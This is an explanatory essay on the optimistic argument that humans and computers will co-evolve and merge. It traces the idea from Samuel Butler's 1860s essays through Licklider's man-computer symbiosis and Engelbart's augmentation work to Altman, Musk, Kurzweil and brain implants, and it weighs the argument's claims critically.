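# The optimistic argument that humans and computers will co-evolve and merge

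## What does it mean to say that people will merge with computers?

A merger of people and computers is a union so close that the two act and think as one system. The writers and engineers who expect it argue that machines will not push humanity aside, because people will evolve with them and eventually become one with them. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls this "the merge". In his 2017 blog post *The Merge*, he wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the date between 2025 and 2075. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has named 2045 since his book *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005, according to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*. His "singularity" is a supposed future point after which technical change is too fast for unaided people to follow.

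People use the word "merge" for different things. Altman wrote that we might plug electrodes into our brains, or might all just become "really close friends with a chatbot". The first would require brain surgery, while some people already do the second. Vance's *The Merge*, a *LIFE* magazine story that shares Altman's title, describes a moment when flesh and machine become one, whereas Altman expects the merge to be gradual and thinks it has already started.

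### Co-evolution, augmentation and replacement

Co-evolution means that people change their tools and the tools change people's skills, habits and institutions in return. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) traces this process in recommender systems, the programs that suggest videos, products or routes. Engineers train a recommender on users' choices, its suggestions influence their next choices, and those choices become new training data. Altman wrote in 2017 that people and AI were already co-evolving.

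None of this requires a merger, since a driver and a navigation app can shape each other for years and remain separate. The loop can also have bad results. Pedreschi and colleagues cite a traffic simulation by Cornacchia and colleagues in which navigation services could lengthen journeys and raise emissions once enough drivers used them. The loop is also hard to demonstrate, because a researcher would need to record the suggestions, the users' reactions and the retraining over many rounds, and platforms rarely publish such data. *Socioduality* (2026), a paper on human-AI interaction, cautions that a single run of exchanges between a person and an AI does not necessarily cause lasting change.

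Augmentation means using a machine to increase what a person can do, rather than to do the task without them. Replacement means that machines take over what people did, whether in a task, in a job or as the leading form of intelligence. In May 2026 Altman wrote that OpenAI wants tools that "augment and elevate people", not entities that replace them. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, contrasts this with Altman's statement that entire classes of jobs will go away, and finds the reassurance hollow. Augmentation and replacement can happen together. For example, a program that augments one translator so that she can do the work of four may replace three other translators.

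### Four degrees of merger

The loosest form of merging is steady reliance on a device. The owner keeps it close, uses it all day and would do noticeably worse without it, but can still put it down. A phone is the usual example. Dean Ball gives a subtler one in *Humanity's Next Leap*, an early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. His earphones sample the surrounding noise dozens of times a second, distinguish a shout from a siren, soften harsh sounds and play him the altered sound, which he prefers to what he hears without them.

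The next kind of merging is shared thinking with an AI system, in which a person and a program work on the same problem in a loop and adjust to each other. Someone who drafts an argument with a chatbot, reads its objections and rewrites is doing this in a small way. Rekimoto (2019), in *Homo Cyberneticus*, describes a tighter loop. The user mouths words silently, an ultrasound probe images the inside of the mouth, and a neural network turns the images into speech. The user listens and corrects the next movement, so the person and the network both learn. Rekimoto proposes calling this human-AI "integration" instead of the usual "interaction". The skill is closer to playing an instrument than to reasoning, so this is a better example of mutual adjustment than of shared thinking. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024) applies the idea to whole populations and defends the claim that many people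 are becoming nodes in a global brain network.

Most people picture merging with a computer as getting a brain implant. Such an implant is one kind of brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that carries signals from the brain to a computer or from a computer to the brain. Noland Arbaugh, who was paralyzed from the neck down in a 2016 accident, became the first person to receive an implant from Elon Musk's company Neuralink on January 28, 2024. A surgeon removed a circle of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads studded with electrodes into his motor cortex, the region that controls movement. The electrodes pick up the electrical activity of nearby neurons, and the implant sends it wirelessly to a computer, which moves a cursor where Arbaugh intends. Before he had the implant, he tapped a screen with a stick held in his mouth.

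Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". But the implant Vance describes detects an intention to move and moves a cursor, which restores a great deal to a paralyzed man but is still far from letting him think jointly with an AI. *Humanos e Inteligencia Artificial*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Ámbito, similarly finds that most BCI research aims to restore speech, movement and independence, and remains far from raising a healthy person's intelligence. A gentler way to reach the brain is even further off. Subsense, a start-up that Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, wants to send in magnetically controlled nanoparticles through the nose, but its work is still preclinical and includes experiments on mice (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

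In the most extreme form of merging, a machine replaces the brain. This could happen gradually. In the Scientific American interview *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Schneider imagines a shop in 2040 that plans to sell a package named "Merge", which would move all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years. It could also happen by uploading, the hypothetical copying or transfer of a mind from a brain to a computer. Schneider's example in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) comes from Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, in which Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumor, pays a company to scan his brain and run the result in an android body. The scan works, but Sullivan finds afterward that he is still the man with the tumor. Nobody has carried out either procedure, but Schneider notes that many transhumanists, who favor using technology to take people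 beyond their present biological limits, see uploading as the key to their whole project.

### Sliding from one degree to another

Speakers move between these degrees quickly, sometimes within a sentence. Interviewed in Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk said that Neuralink would put "a chip and a bunch of tiny wires" in the skull, then added that people already have this "in a weird way", since their phones, computers and watches form an extra layer on their cognition. Kurzweil told the audience at Subsense that the ultimate aim was to merge the smartphone with the brain. His longer forecast covers all of these degrees. Mediafax reports that he counts the messages and photographs people leave online as the first steps, followed by digital copies of particular people, then implants, then tiny robots in the brain.

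At the TED conference in 2026, the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix predicted that his listeners would resist a brain chip for a while, "the way you did with the smartphone", and then give in, according to a press report that the Center for Genetics and Society (2026) reposted.

All of these speakers use the popularity of phones as evidence about surgery, or about something stranger than surgery. People do readily adopt a useful device that they can leave in a drawer. That does not show that healthy people would let a surgeon open their skulls for one, or that the link would carry anything as rich as a thought. The popularity of phones also has no bearing on whether Jake Sullivan's android is Jake Sullivan.

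Advocates can answer that there is no sharp line to cross. Ball calls the merge "a complex spectrum", dates its start to the invention of writing, and asks whether earphones and headsets are already neural interfaces of a kind. He may well be right that the merge is gradual, but there could still be a step that nobody manages to take, and we can't tell much about where it is from the easy steps. Ball allows for this when he writes that perhaps all we need is a breakthrough in user interface design. In that case, the process could stop at shared thinking and no one would need an implant.

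### Will it happen, and would it be good?

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a set of short statements by executives and philosophers, has a heading that contains two questions, "Can we merge our brains with AI? Should we?" Someone can answer yes to one and no to the other. Torres thinks the merge has begun and is appalled, while a transhumanist could long for uploading but doubt that anyone will ever manage it. Kurzweil's contribution treats the two questions as one. He says people expand how they think and "that's the definition of humans", which makes merging sound both certain and right without an argument for either.

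Altman predicts that the merge "probably cannot be stopped", because science eventually achieves whatever physics permits. He also considers it "probably our best-case scenario", because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict, and a single team would not. However, his evidence for the prediction counts against this favorable judgment. As signs that the merge has started, he says that phones direct what we do and feeds determine how we feel, and he admits that he became addicted to the internet and misses his attention span.

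"Best case" is also a comparison, and it sets a low standard if the alternative is extinction. In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher sets a higher standard for optimists, who must believe that the good prevails over the bad by a clear margin, not just that things could be worse or will improve slightly. A techno-optimist then has to defend four premises: about the facts, about what is valuable, about whether the facts measure up to those values, and about technology's part in the result. Danaher concludes that strong forms of the view are indefensible but that a modest form, which rests on what people choose to do, may survive. This modest form fits poorly with a merge nobody can stop, but better with the call for worldwide coordination at the end of Altman's post.

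### The optimistic argument in five claims

Altman, Musk, Kurzweil and Ball stress different things, but one can assemble a common argument from what they say.

1. People have always joined with their tools. Ball's case is writing. Before it, he argues, nobody could look at a thought or keep track of a long chain of causes, so the invention altered the mind and did more than serve it. History and psychology can show how deep such changes go. Whether a notebook or a phone thereby becomes part of someone's mind is a question for philosophy, where the thesis of the extended mind holds that tools outside the skull can be literal parts of it.

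2. Person and machine do better together than either does alone. The name for this condition is complementarity, and the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider built his "man-computer symbiosis" of 1960 on it. Gruber (2017), in *How AI Can Enhance Our Memory, Work, and Social Lives*, put the hope in a slogan: "Every time a machine gets smarter, we all get smarter." Ball supplies a reason, which is that much human know-how is tacit, and an AI may need close contact with people to use it. Experiments can test the claim if they measure the person, the machine and the pair on the same task. A pair that beats the person but loses to the machine gives an employer no reason to keep the person, so data on jobs and wages matter here too.

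3. Computing advances so fast that the union will tighten. Altman points to exponential growth in hardware and in the number of people working on AI. Kurzweil expects computers to reach human intelligence in 2029 and robots in the brain's capillaries to multiply intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Trends in chips and AI systems bear on how good the computers will get. How close the union gets depends on something else: the safety and durability of implants, and their information rate, the number of bits that pass through a channel each second, often called bandwidth. Computers could improve enormously while the link to the brain barely changed.

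4. Those who join will not be overtaken. The worry is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking. Without a faster link, Musk said in an interview covered by Fortune (2024), AI will grow "bored" waiting for people who communicate at a few bits per second: "It's like talking to a tree." Ball thinks augmenting the brain is likely the only way to keep up, and he expects those who merge to outcompete those who do not. (Outcompeting one's neighbors is a different thing from keeping pace with an AI, and the first could happen without the second.) No one has merged in the sense this claim needs, so there are no direct data. The evidence has to come from theory, and from cases in which people already try to direct machines faster than themselves.

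5. The result is a better life. For patients the case is concrete. Arbaugh, speaking of his dependence on his family, told Vance that he drew in resources and gave nothing back, and the implant held out the prospect of some purpose. Clinical results and patients' own testimony can settle how far such hopes come true. For healthy people the promises are larger (greater intelligence, a much longer life) and the evidence is missing. Musk himself would wait until thousands of patients had used implants for years. Philosophy has to say whether the one who enjoys the benefits would still be the same person, and Torres raises a political question as well: who would own the computers that the digital minds run on, and who would get in?

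Some of these claims could be true and others false. The first two could be true even if nobody ever interacts with a computer more closely than by talking to a chatbot. The fourth is the main reason for urgency, because a healthy person who would be overtaken even with an implant has much less reason to accept its risks.

### Two rival pictures

In one rival picture, machines stay tools. They may become far more capable, and people may depend on them heavily, but people set the goals and the line between user and tool stays roughly where it is. Altman's May 2026 sentence about building tools fits this picture better than the merge. In the other picture, machines replace people, first in jobs and perhaps eventually as the leading form of intelligence. Successionists, who think digital minds may rightly take humanity's place, would accept or even welcome that outcome. In 2017 Altman described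 this replacement by calling humanity the "biological bootloader" of digital intelligence, after the small program that starts a computer and then has nothing further to do.

In his 2017 post, Altman offers only two possibilities: people merge successfully with machines, or they serve as the bootloader for their successors. Those are the only possibilities only if machines cannot remain tools. Altman's argument that people will build things smarter than themselves does not establish that, because the conflict he fears also requires a machine that wants to dominate. If engineers can build very capable systems without that desire, machines could remain tools. Ball's version of the worry is harder to dismiss because it doesn't require a hostile machine. He expects that even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, the systems would produce more information and inventions than people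 could follow with their current brains.

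## Where did the idea come from?

Long before anyone built an electronic computer, people imagined machines as humanity's successors and as additions to the human body. One man published both ideas in the same colonial newspaper, two years apart.

### Samuel Butler argues with himself

Samuel Butler, later famous for the satirical novel *Erewhon*, was a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *Origin of Species*. In 1862 he explained the theory in a dialogue for the *Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. A copy reached Darwin, who found it so clear and accurate that he sent it to an editor, hoping it would be reprinted. Butler then applied the theory to machines in two essays, both of which are in the posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces* (1914).

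"Darwin Among the Machines" was published on June 13, 1863, as a letter to the editor that Samuel Butler signed "Cellarius". It proposes that machines form a new kingdom of life beside the plants and animals. They all descend from the lever, and the latest include the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day. People keep and improve the machines that serve them and drop the rest, so machines evolve through their usefulness to people, much as animals evolve through natural selection. Butler also gave an example of a vestigial organ. He wrote that the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe is the remnant of a broad foot that once let smokers rest the hot pipe on a table.

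Butler argued that machines develop much faster than animals, and that inventors keep giving them more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expected to do for them what intellect has done for us. Eventually they would be superior. People would then live with machines as horses and dogs now live with people, probably in more comfort than before, because the machines would still need someone to build, feed and repair them. That protection would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, yet Butler wrote that nothing would please us more than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

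The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler treats the objection that this is impossible as proof that the enslavement has already begun. But being unable to give something up doesn't mean that it rules us, since we couldn't give up roofs either. His point about self-acting power is much better, because a machine that regulates itself leaves its owner with fewer decisions to make.

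The *Press* printed Butler's "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "drunken night thoughts") on July 29, 1865, after he had returned to England. In it he blames a late glass of whisky for the essay and corrects "a previous correspondent of this paper", meaning himself. He now says it was a mistake to treat machines as separate creatures, because a machine is a limb that a person has outside the body. He argues that other animals had to wait millions of years for their limbs to change, but people add new ones by forethought, which makes a human being a "vertebrate machinate mammal".

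Butler thought the new limbs also changed their owner. In his account, an ape that carried a stick for long enough got used to standing upright, then found that the stick also worked as a weapon and a lever. Handling more things gave the ape more to notice, so its mind grew along with its body. Bees have no proper hands and cannot add limbs to themselves, which Butler believed was why their civilization hardly changes. Human children are born into whatever limbs their ancestors added. Butler counted an umbrella as one of these limbs, and a pocket-book as part of its owner's memory.

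This is already a theory of co-evolution, though Butler had little evidence for it. Fossils found since his time show that human ancestors walked upright long before the oldest known stone tools, but wooden sticks would have rotted, so this doesn't rule out his theory. His other evidence is a ranking of peoples by their implements, based on colonial prejudice rather than data, in which he declares Chinese civilization as fixed as an ants' nest.

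Butler saw that if tools are part of the body, the rich can buy more body than the poor. A rich man who can board a steamer for England whenever he likes has legs that a poor man lacks. Butler concludes that the main varieties of the human race are the rich and the poor, and that the Rothschilds, the banking family, are the most astonishing organisms the world has seen. He is joking, but he raises the same question as Torres, who asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on. Butler also lists a coachman among the organs of a fully developed gentleman, though the coachman might see the arrangement differently, as might the workers whom the 1863 letter pictures as slaves tending the engines.

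The second essay does not really refute the first, because it drops the subject of self-acting power. An umbrella goes where its owner takes it, so "limb" is a fair description. The description becomes less accurate as a machine makes more of its own decisions, and neither essay explains how to tell when it no longer applies.

### Brains in cylinders and pumps under the skin

Butler's gentleman could put down his umbrella, but the crystallographer J. D. Bernal proposed a permanent merger in *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, a short book of 1929. He imagined that after 60 to 120 years in an ordinary body, a person might have surgeons move the brain into a cylinder of circulating fluid and wire its nerves to artificial senses and limbs. These brains could connect to one another and share thoughts, and the compound mind could outlive its members by replacing them one at a time. Bernal expected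 many people to refuse. The altered ones might leave for space and keep the Earth as a kind of human zoo, so well run that the inhabitants would not notice. Butler had imagined people as the pets of machines, but the keepers of Bernal's zoo were altered humans. The book is entirely speculative, but it describes much of the most extreme form of merger years before the first programmable electronic computer. It does not include machines that think, and the brains in Bernal's cylinders still do all the thinking.

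The word "cyborg", short for "cybernetic organism", dates from September 1960, when Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline of Rockland State Hospital in New York published *Cyborgs and Space* in the magazine *Astronautics*. They wanted to adapt astronauts' bodies to space instead of surrounding them with an Earth-like environment. Their example was a rat with a small pump under its skin that released a chemical at a slow, steady rate. Similar devices would regulate an astronaut's body without his attention, leaving him free to explore and think. The original cyborg was therefore a person whose body had changed so that the mind could carry on as before. How much a machine contributes to a person's thinking need not depend on whether it is inside the body.

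### Licklider's fig tree

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, J. C. R. Licklider (1960) hoped that brains and computers would be "coupled together very tightly" and that the partnership would "think as no human brain has ever thought". He planned for people to work with the computer at a desk, with nothing implanted in the brain.

Licklider's model was a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the wasp, whose larva lives in the tree's ovary and depends on it for food. Biologists call such a partnership between unlike organisms symbiosis, and Licklider borrowed the word to distinguish his idea from two existing arrangements. In the first, "mechanically extended man", the machine extends a person's arm or eye, and the person supplies all of the direction. Butler's umbrella is an example. In the second, engineers had tried to automate a system completely and fallen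 short, so operators stayed on to do whatever the machines could not. Licklider wrote that those people were there "more to help than to be helped". He knew of no true man-computer symbiosis so far.

To show why anyone would want one, he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went into preparing to think: finding information, plotting graphs, and showing an assistant how to plot them. Once he needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, but no two of the experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He spent several hours calculating to make the results comparable, then saw what he needed to know in a few seconds. He was more embarrassed to find that he chose problems largely by how much clerical work they needed, and much less by whether he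 was clever enough to solve them.

This is weak evidence. Licklider studied only himself, and he stopped keeping detailed records when he found that keeping them was becoming the main thing he did. He admitted that the sample was inadequate and that his case might not be typical.

If the figure is right, though, a machine that did all of the preparatory work instantly would leave 15 percent of the original time, so he could do the same thinking nearly seven times as fast. He would also gain from tackling the problems he had been avoiding. But a better computer could not speed up the original work any further unless it also took over some of the remaining 15 percent. The 85 percent is therefore a strong reason to want a helper, but it also implies that the person soon becomes the slow part of the pair.

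Besides speed, Licklider wanted computers to help people while they were still working out what the problem was. Computers of the time solved problems that someone had already stated completely, and the work stopped if a case came up that the programmer had not foreseen. He also wanted computers to keep up with events. To show how far they were from doing so, he imagined directing a battle with the usual methods. The commander formulates his problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. Next week the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it. It prints a sheet of paper 20 feet long that only suggests a tactic needing further simulation, and by then the battle is long over.

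### Who would do what

Licklider based the division of labor on what people and computers each did badly. He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" that nevertheless run many processes in parallel and can change their plans as they learn. Computers were fast and exact but did only one or a few elementary things at a time, in the order set by their programs.

People would therefore set the goals, ask the questions, form the hypotheses and judge the results. They would vaguely remember, for example, that someone did relevant work around 1947, and which journals might have published it. They would also handle rare events that no programmer had provided for, which matter because it is fairly likely that one of them will happen, even though each is unlikely. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test the model against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It could also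 evaluate a proposed course of action when there was enough basis for a formal statistical analysis. It would help with diagnosis and pattern recognition where it could, but with "a clearly secondary status".

Licklider expected the division of labor between people and computers to shift. People would set the goals, he wrote, "at least in the early years". He also thought that in many tasks their contributions would blend so thoroughly that nobody could separate them neatly. This is the closest his paper comes to describing a merger. His example is a computer that suggests the course of action the person's intuition had already favored.

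### What had to exist first

Most of the equipment did not exist in 1960, so the second half of the paper lists what had to be built. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought. The remedy was time-sharing, which engineers were already working on. A time-shared computer switches among many users so quickly that each seems to have it alone. Licklider also pictured "thinking centers" 10 or 15 years in the future that would combine a library with a computer, and a network of fast lines connecting the centers.

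Memory was the next obstacle. Storing a useful part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at 1960 prices, billions of dollars. Licklider proposed storing mainly the numbers and references and leaving the rest in books, which he considered beautifully engineered. People also needed to find things by partial names and patterns without searching through everything. He recommended Edward Fredkin's "trie" memory, a branching structure that the computer follows one letter at a time. Someone looking for "Egan, J. P." who found nothing would be only a step or two from "Egan, James".

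Licklider thought language might be the most serious difficulty. People tell one another what to achieve, but programmers had to tell a computer each step in order. A traveler going from Boston to Los Angeles, he observed, doesn't need every turn written out and just keeps reducing the distance left. He saw two ways to let people instruct computers by goals. Programs might learn to devise their own procedures, or a person might call up ready-made pieces of program by name and string them together like words. He thought the second was simpler and that researchers had neglected it.

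Licklider turned last to the equipment through which people and computers would communicate. Most computers offered nothing better than an electric typewriter. He wanted a desktop display on which a person and a computer could both write and draw, so that the person could sketch a rough curve and the computer could tidy it. He also considered speech, partly because generals and company presidents could not leave their work to learn typing. He thought a useful speech system would need a vocabulary of about 2,000 words and might take five years to develop. He suspected that a company president would want a computer only as a hobby, whereas a military commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision.

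### An interim of 10 or 500 years

Unlike many later enthusiasts for a merger, Licklider did not treat the partnership as permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what people considered their own, and he pointed to a program by Herbert Gelernter that proved geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. He was willing to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", partly to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", among whom he counted himself.

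Licklider expected that, until then, people and computers would make the main intellectual advances together. A study group on Air Force research had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reasoned that this left five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it. He added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500", but that those years should be the most creative and exciting in human history.

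The fig tree stops being a good comparison here, because a fig wasp cannot learn to live without figs, but Licklider's computers might learn to think without people. The symbiosis would then have been a stage in the computers' development. His case for it would still hold, since a wonderful interim is worth having, particularly if it lasts 500 years. But he offers no support to anyone who wants the partnership to keep people in charge permanently.

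### Engelbart's system

Douglas Engelbart came to the idea of the same machine in a different way. He told the story in a mid-1980s memoir that accompanies *Doug Engelbart Introduction by Charles Irby*. In 1951 he was a young electrical engineer looking for the most useful thing he could do with his life. He decided that humanity's problems were becoming more complex and urgent faster than people were getting better at solving them. He had serviced radar screens in the Navy, and he pictured himself at a large screen, thinking by moving symbols, while colleagues at other screens worked on the same material.

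Eleven years later, Engelbart (1962) added a theory to this picture in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the Air Force. He defined augmenting human intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. In one example, an architect designs a building at a screen three feet wide. A computer "clerk" shows him the structure from any side and warns him that one window will reflect the sun onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

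The central idea is that people always think with the help of things they have learned or made. The framework chapter of Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* treats a human and the language, artifacts and methodology he is trained to use as a single system, abbreviated H-LAM/T. Someone who writes a memo needs a pen, but also the words, the idea of what a memo is, a method for planning one and years of practice. Engelbart accepted the term "intelligence amplification" for his goal, but specified that native human intelligence would stay the same and the amplified intelligence would belong to the whole system.

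This is a merger in one sense, since he refuses to credit either part alone, but he also keeps the parts distinct. The human and the artifacts are two domains with an interface between them, and he says that such interfaces have existed for as long as people have used tools. When someone types, the interface is where fingers meet keys, but the more important processes happen inside the typist and the machine.

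Engelbart was most interested in how a change in one component spreads to others. He imagined a writing machine with a stylus that could read typed lines and copy them into a new draft. At first the machine only saves the writer typing. Then she finds she can write down her thoughts in any order and rearrange them afterward, so she attempts more complicated arguments. To support those, she starts keeping special files that would have been too much trouble before. Her new way of working then creates a use for further tools.

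Engelbart also ran the experiment in reverse by tying a pencil to a brick, which made writing slower, less precise and tiring. He asked what would have become of record-keeping, government or long chains of calculation if every pencil had been like that. He proposed that the means people have for handling symbols outside the head directly affect how their language and their capacity for intellectual work evolve. The experiment showed only that a clumsy tool slows writing. Engelbart presented the larger claim about language and thought as a hypothesis that he was assuming for the sake of discussion.

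### The human side lags

In his later writing Engelbart divided the system into a "tool system", which holds the technology, and a "human system", which holds the skills, language, customs, procedures and organizations. He wanted people to guide the co-evolution of the two deliberately, and was still urging this in a 1992 article that Elon University quotes in its record of predictions.

Engelbart worried that technology was changing too fast. When tools changed slowly, people had generations to work out what else ought to change, and they hardly noticed themselves doing it. He wrote in the memoir that technology now advanced in large, quick steps and had "inappropriately been driving the whole". He predicted that the human system would come under critical stress and that many institutions would pass their elastic limit and break. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Advancing on the Co-Evolution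 Frontier* adds that the mismatch could leave people "de-augmented", or less capable than before.

Engelbart gave no measurement of the lag, but one of his own inventions is a good test case. His laboratory built a five-key keyset that a person plays in chords with one hand while using the mouse with the other. His young children learned the code in less than a week, and practiced users became very fluent. The mouse eventually came into general use, but the keyset did not. Engelbart compared the demand for easy tools to a preference for tricycles, when a few hours of practice would let people ride a bicycle. Perhaps the human system was lagging, as he thought, or perhaps most people decided they didn't need the extra speed. These explanations call for different remedies, but they are hard to tell apart from the outside.

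### Lifting itself by the bootstraps

Engelbart's remedy was to have researchers augment themselves first. He recommended starting with computer programmers, partly because a programmer can work on realistic problems alone and it is easy to check whether a program runs. His main reason was that the researchers were programmers themselves, so anything that made programmers more effective would also speed up the research. He said the kind of programming the team should get good at was "the kind that you find you have to do in your research."

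In the plan's second stage, one group would keep building tools for the researchers while another turned the results into systems for everyone else. Engelbart described the first group as "lifting itself by the bootstraps" up the scale of intellectual capability, and bootstrapping became his name for the method. His on-screen summary in 1968, reproduced by the Doug Engelbart Institute, described it as building an experimental system for its builders to use every day.

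Engelbart had first wanted controlled experiments with trained subjects and careful records. By 1962 he preferred to let four to six energetic people work freely. He argued that if they made progress it would be obvious, and that if nothing was obvious after a year or so, they could add more science then. This is a sensible way to invent things quickly but a poor way to find out whether they help anyone else, because the judges are the inventors, who chose the problems, enjoy the work and have spent months learning the system. Engelbart expected trouble beyond the group, and wrote that getting society to accept the new techniques might turn out to be "the most critical problem of all".

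### What the two programs produced

In late 1962 Licklider took charge of the new computing office at ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Engelbart came to him with his report and a proposal. Other agencies had turned Engelbart down. One said he would never find the staff in Palo Alto because it was so far from the centers of computer expertise. Engelbart recalled that Licklider had just been advertising man-computer symbiosis and could hardly say no. Engelbart had ARPA funding by early 1963.

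The first year went badly. Engelbart had asked for a computer of his own, but Licklider wanted him to connect by telephone line to a machine hundreds of miles away in Santa Monica, which an ARPA contractor was converting to time-sharing. The small computer that managed the connection cost more than $100,000 and read its programs from paper tape. Engelbart credits the project's survival to Robert Taylor, a psychologist at NASA who found extra money for it and later ran the ARPA office.

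With that support, Engelbart's group built NLS, the "online system", for writing, linking and sharing documents on a screen. The group also ran controlled tests on the narrow question of which device was best for pointing at text. It counted errors and the time taken to correct them, and the mouse consistently did best.

Douglas Engelbart showed NLS to a conference in San Francisco in December 1968. He sat on stage at a console connected by two microwave links to his laboratory some 30 miles away, with his screen projected 20 feet wide behind him. For 90 minutes he sorted lists, followed links between documents and worked on a shared screen with a colleague whose face appeared in a corner of it. It was the first time the public had seen a mouse. Charles Irby, who was in the audience, was so impressed that he went to the laboratory the next week, refused to leave until someone interviewed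 him, and ended up working there for seven years.

After the demonstration, Engelbart expected the world to start augmenting itself. "Well, it didn't happen," he wrote. The demonstration proved that such a system could run and that skilled people could use it fluently, but it could not test the 1962 hypothesis that they would think better with it.

The ARPANET began connecting computers in 1969, much as Licklider had pictured with his thinking centers, and Engelbart's laboratory became its second host. Several of his colleagues moved to Xerox's research center and built personal workstations there, and one who had worked on the laboratory's graphics became project manager of the Apple Macintosh. ARPA's support for the laboratory ended in 1977. The Doug Engelbart Institute suggests that perhaps no laboratory before or since has produced so many breakthroughs with so few resources. The institute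 is not a neutral judge, but the laboratory's record is still remarkable, and includes the mouse, on-screen windows and linked documents.

All of these are tools for augmentation. Time-sharing and networks gave more people access to a computer and one another, and the display made the exchange faster. Co-evolution followed, as offices and habits changed around the new machines. But nobody in either program had joined a computer to a brain or shown that anyone would need to.

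### Two camps, one budget

AI researchers of the period wanted machines that could do the thinking themselves. They wrote programs to play chess and prove theorems, and Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote one meant to solve problems in general. The obvious test of such a program is how well it does alone, but Licklider and Engelbart judged programs by how well a person did with them. By that test, a modest program that answered at once could be more useful than a brilliant one that ran overnight.

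The camps disagreed largely about timing. Licklider expected the AI researchers to be right eventually, and his office paid for AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford as well as for Engelbart's work. But if thinking machines were 20 years off, it made sense to build partnerships between people and computers in the meantime. Engelbart went further, arguing that the computers of 1962 were already good enough to start with, so nobody had to wait for more intelligent ones or for an explanation of how the mind works.

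Engelbart felt the distance more than Licklider did. For a while he hoped that AI researchers would share his interests. But in the memoir that Irby introduced, he recalled that whenever he explained his proposals, specialists translated them into the terms of their own field, and the results looked "remarkably pallid". People in information retrieval did the same, and one became angry that Engelbart would not admit to working in that field.

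Even so, he welcomed cleverer machines. He named AI among the fields his researchers should borrow from, and a fictional demonstration in the 1962 report shows where that might lead. People in the story used to add tags and links to their files to help the computer navigate them. Now the computer adds them to help the people, and the narrator remarks that the roles have reversed a little. Another program reviews a team's work and identifies the steps that contributed most and least to the result, giving the members objective scores relative to one another. The narrator reports that this is surprisingly good for morale. Licklider had reserved the judging of contributions for the human partner.

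## Why do its advocates expect a merger to happen?

Licklider and Engelbart treated a close partnership with computers as something people would have to build. Later advocates see a pattern in the history of technology, or of life as a whole, and expect it to lead to a merger whether or not anyone plans one.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that two feedback loops speed up progress in computing. In the first, engineers use the best tools of one generation to make the next, as when they design new chips on computers that run on the old ones. Better tools shorten the next round of work, so computing power per dollar multiplies by a constant factor each year, whereas steady work with fixed tools would add only a constant amount. In the second, people spend more on improving computing as it gets cheaper and more useful, so the growth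 rate itself rises.

Exponential growth usually ends. Kurzweil gives the example of rabbits in a new habitat, which multiply until they run out of food. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, rises fast and then levels off. But he argues that when one method nears its limit, engineers switch to another, and the successive S-curves add up to continuing exponential growth.

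His evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers, from the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. The computing speed that $1,000 would buy kept rising through every change of technology, doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Moore's Law, the shrinking of transistors on a flat chip, was only the latest stage, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to replace it by 2019.

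Kurzweil also gives a small mathematical model, in which *W* is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* is the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to *V*. The growth rate of *W* is then proportional to *W* itself, so both *W* and *V* grow exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, *V* grows faster still.

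The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If each advance is harder than the last, so that *V* rises only with the square root of *W*, the same equations make computing power grow linearly under constant spending. This hardly matters for computing, because Kurzweil has historical data showing that growth was exponential. But the model gives no reason to expect exponential growth in a technology without such a record.

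Even in computing, the second loop seems to have stopped. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that his curve bent upward on a logarithmic chart, where ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he calls it "an absolutely straight line", which means the growth rate is no longer rising. The figures he gives there, 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar in 1939 and 135 billion in the latest machine, work out to a doubling about every year and a half, a remarkable record over more than 80 years.

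### Six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extends the law of accelerating returns to the history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs. Atoms carry information in the first epoch, DNA in the second and brains in the third. In the fourth, people put information into hardware and software. The fifth is the merger, which combines the knowledge in human brains with the speed and memory of machines. In the sixth, the resulting intelligence spreads from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy for computation.

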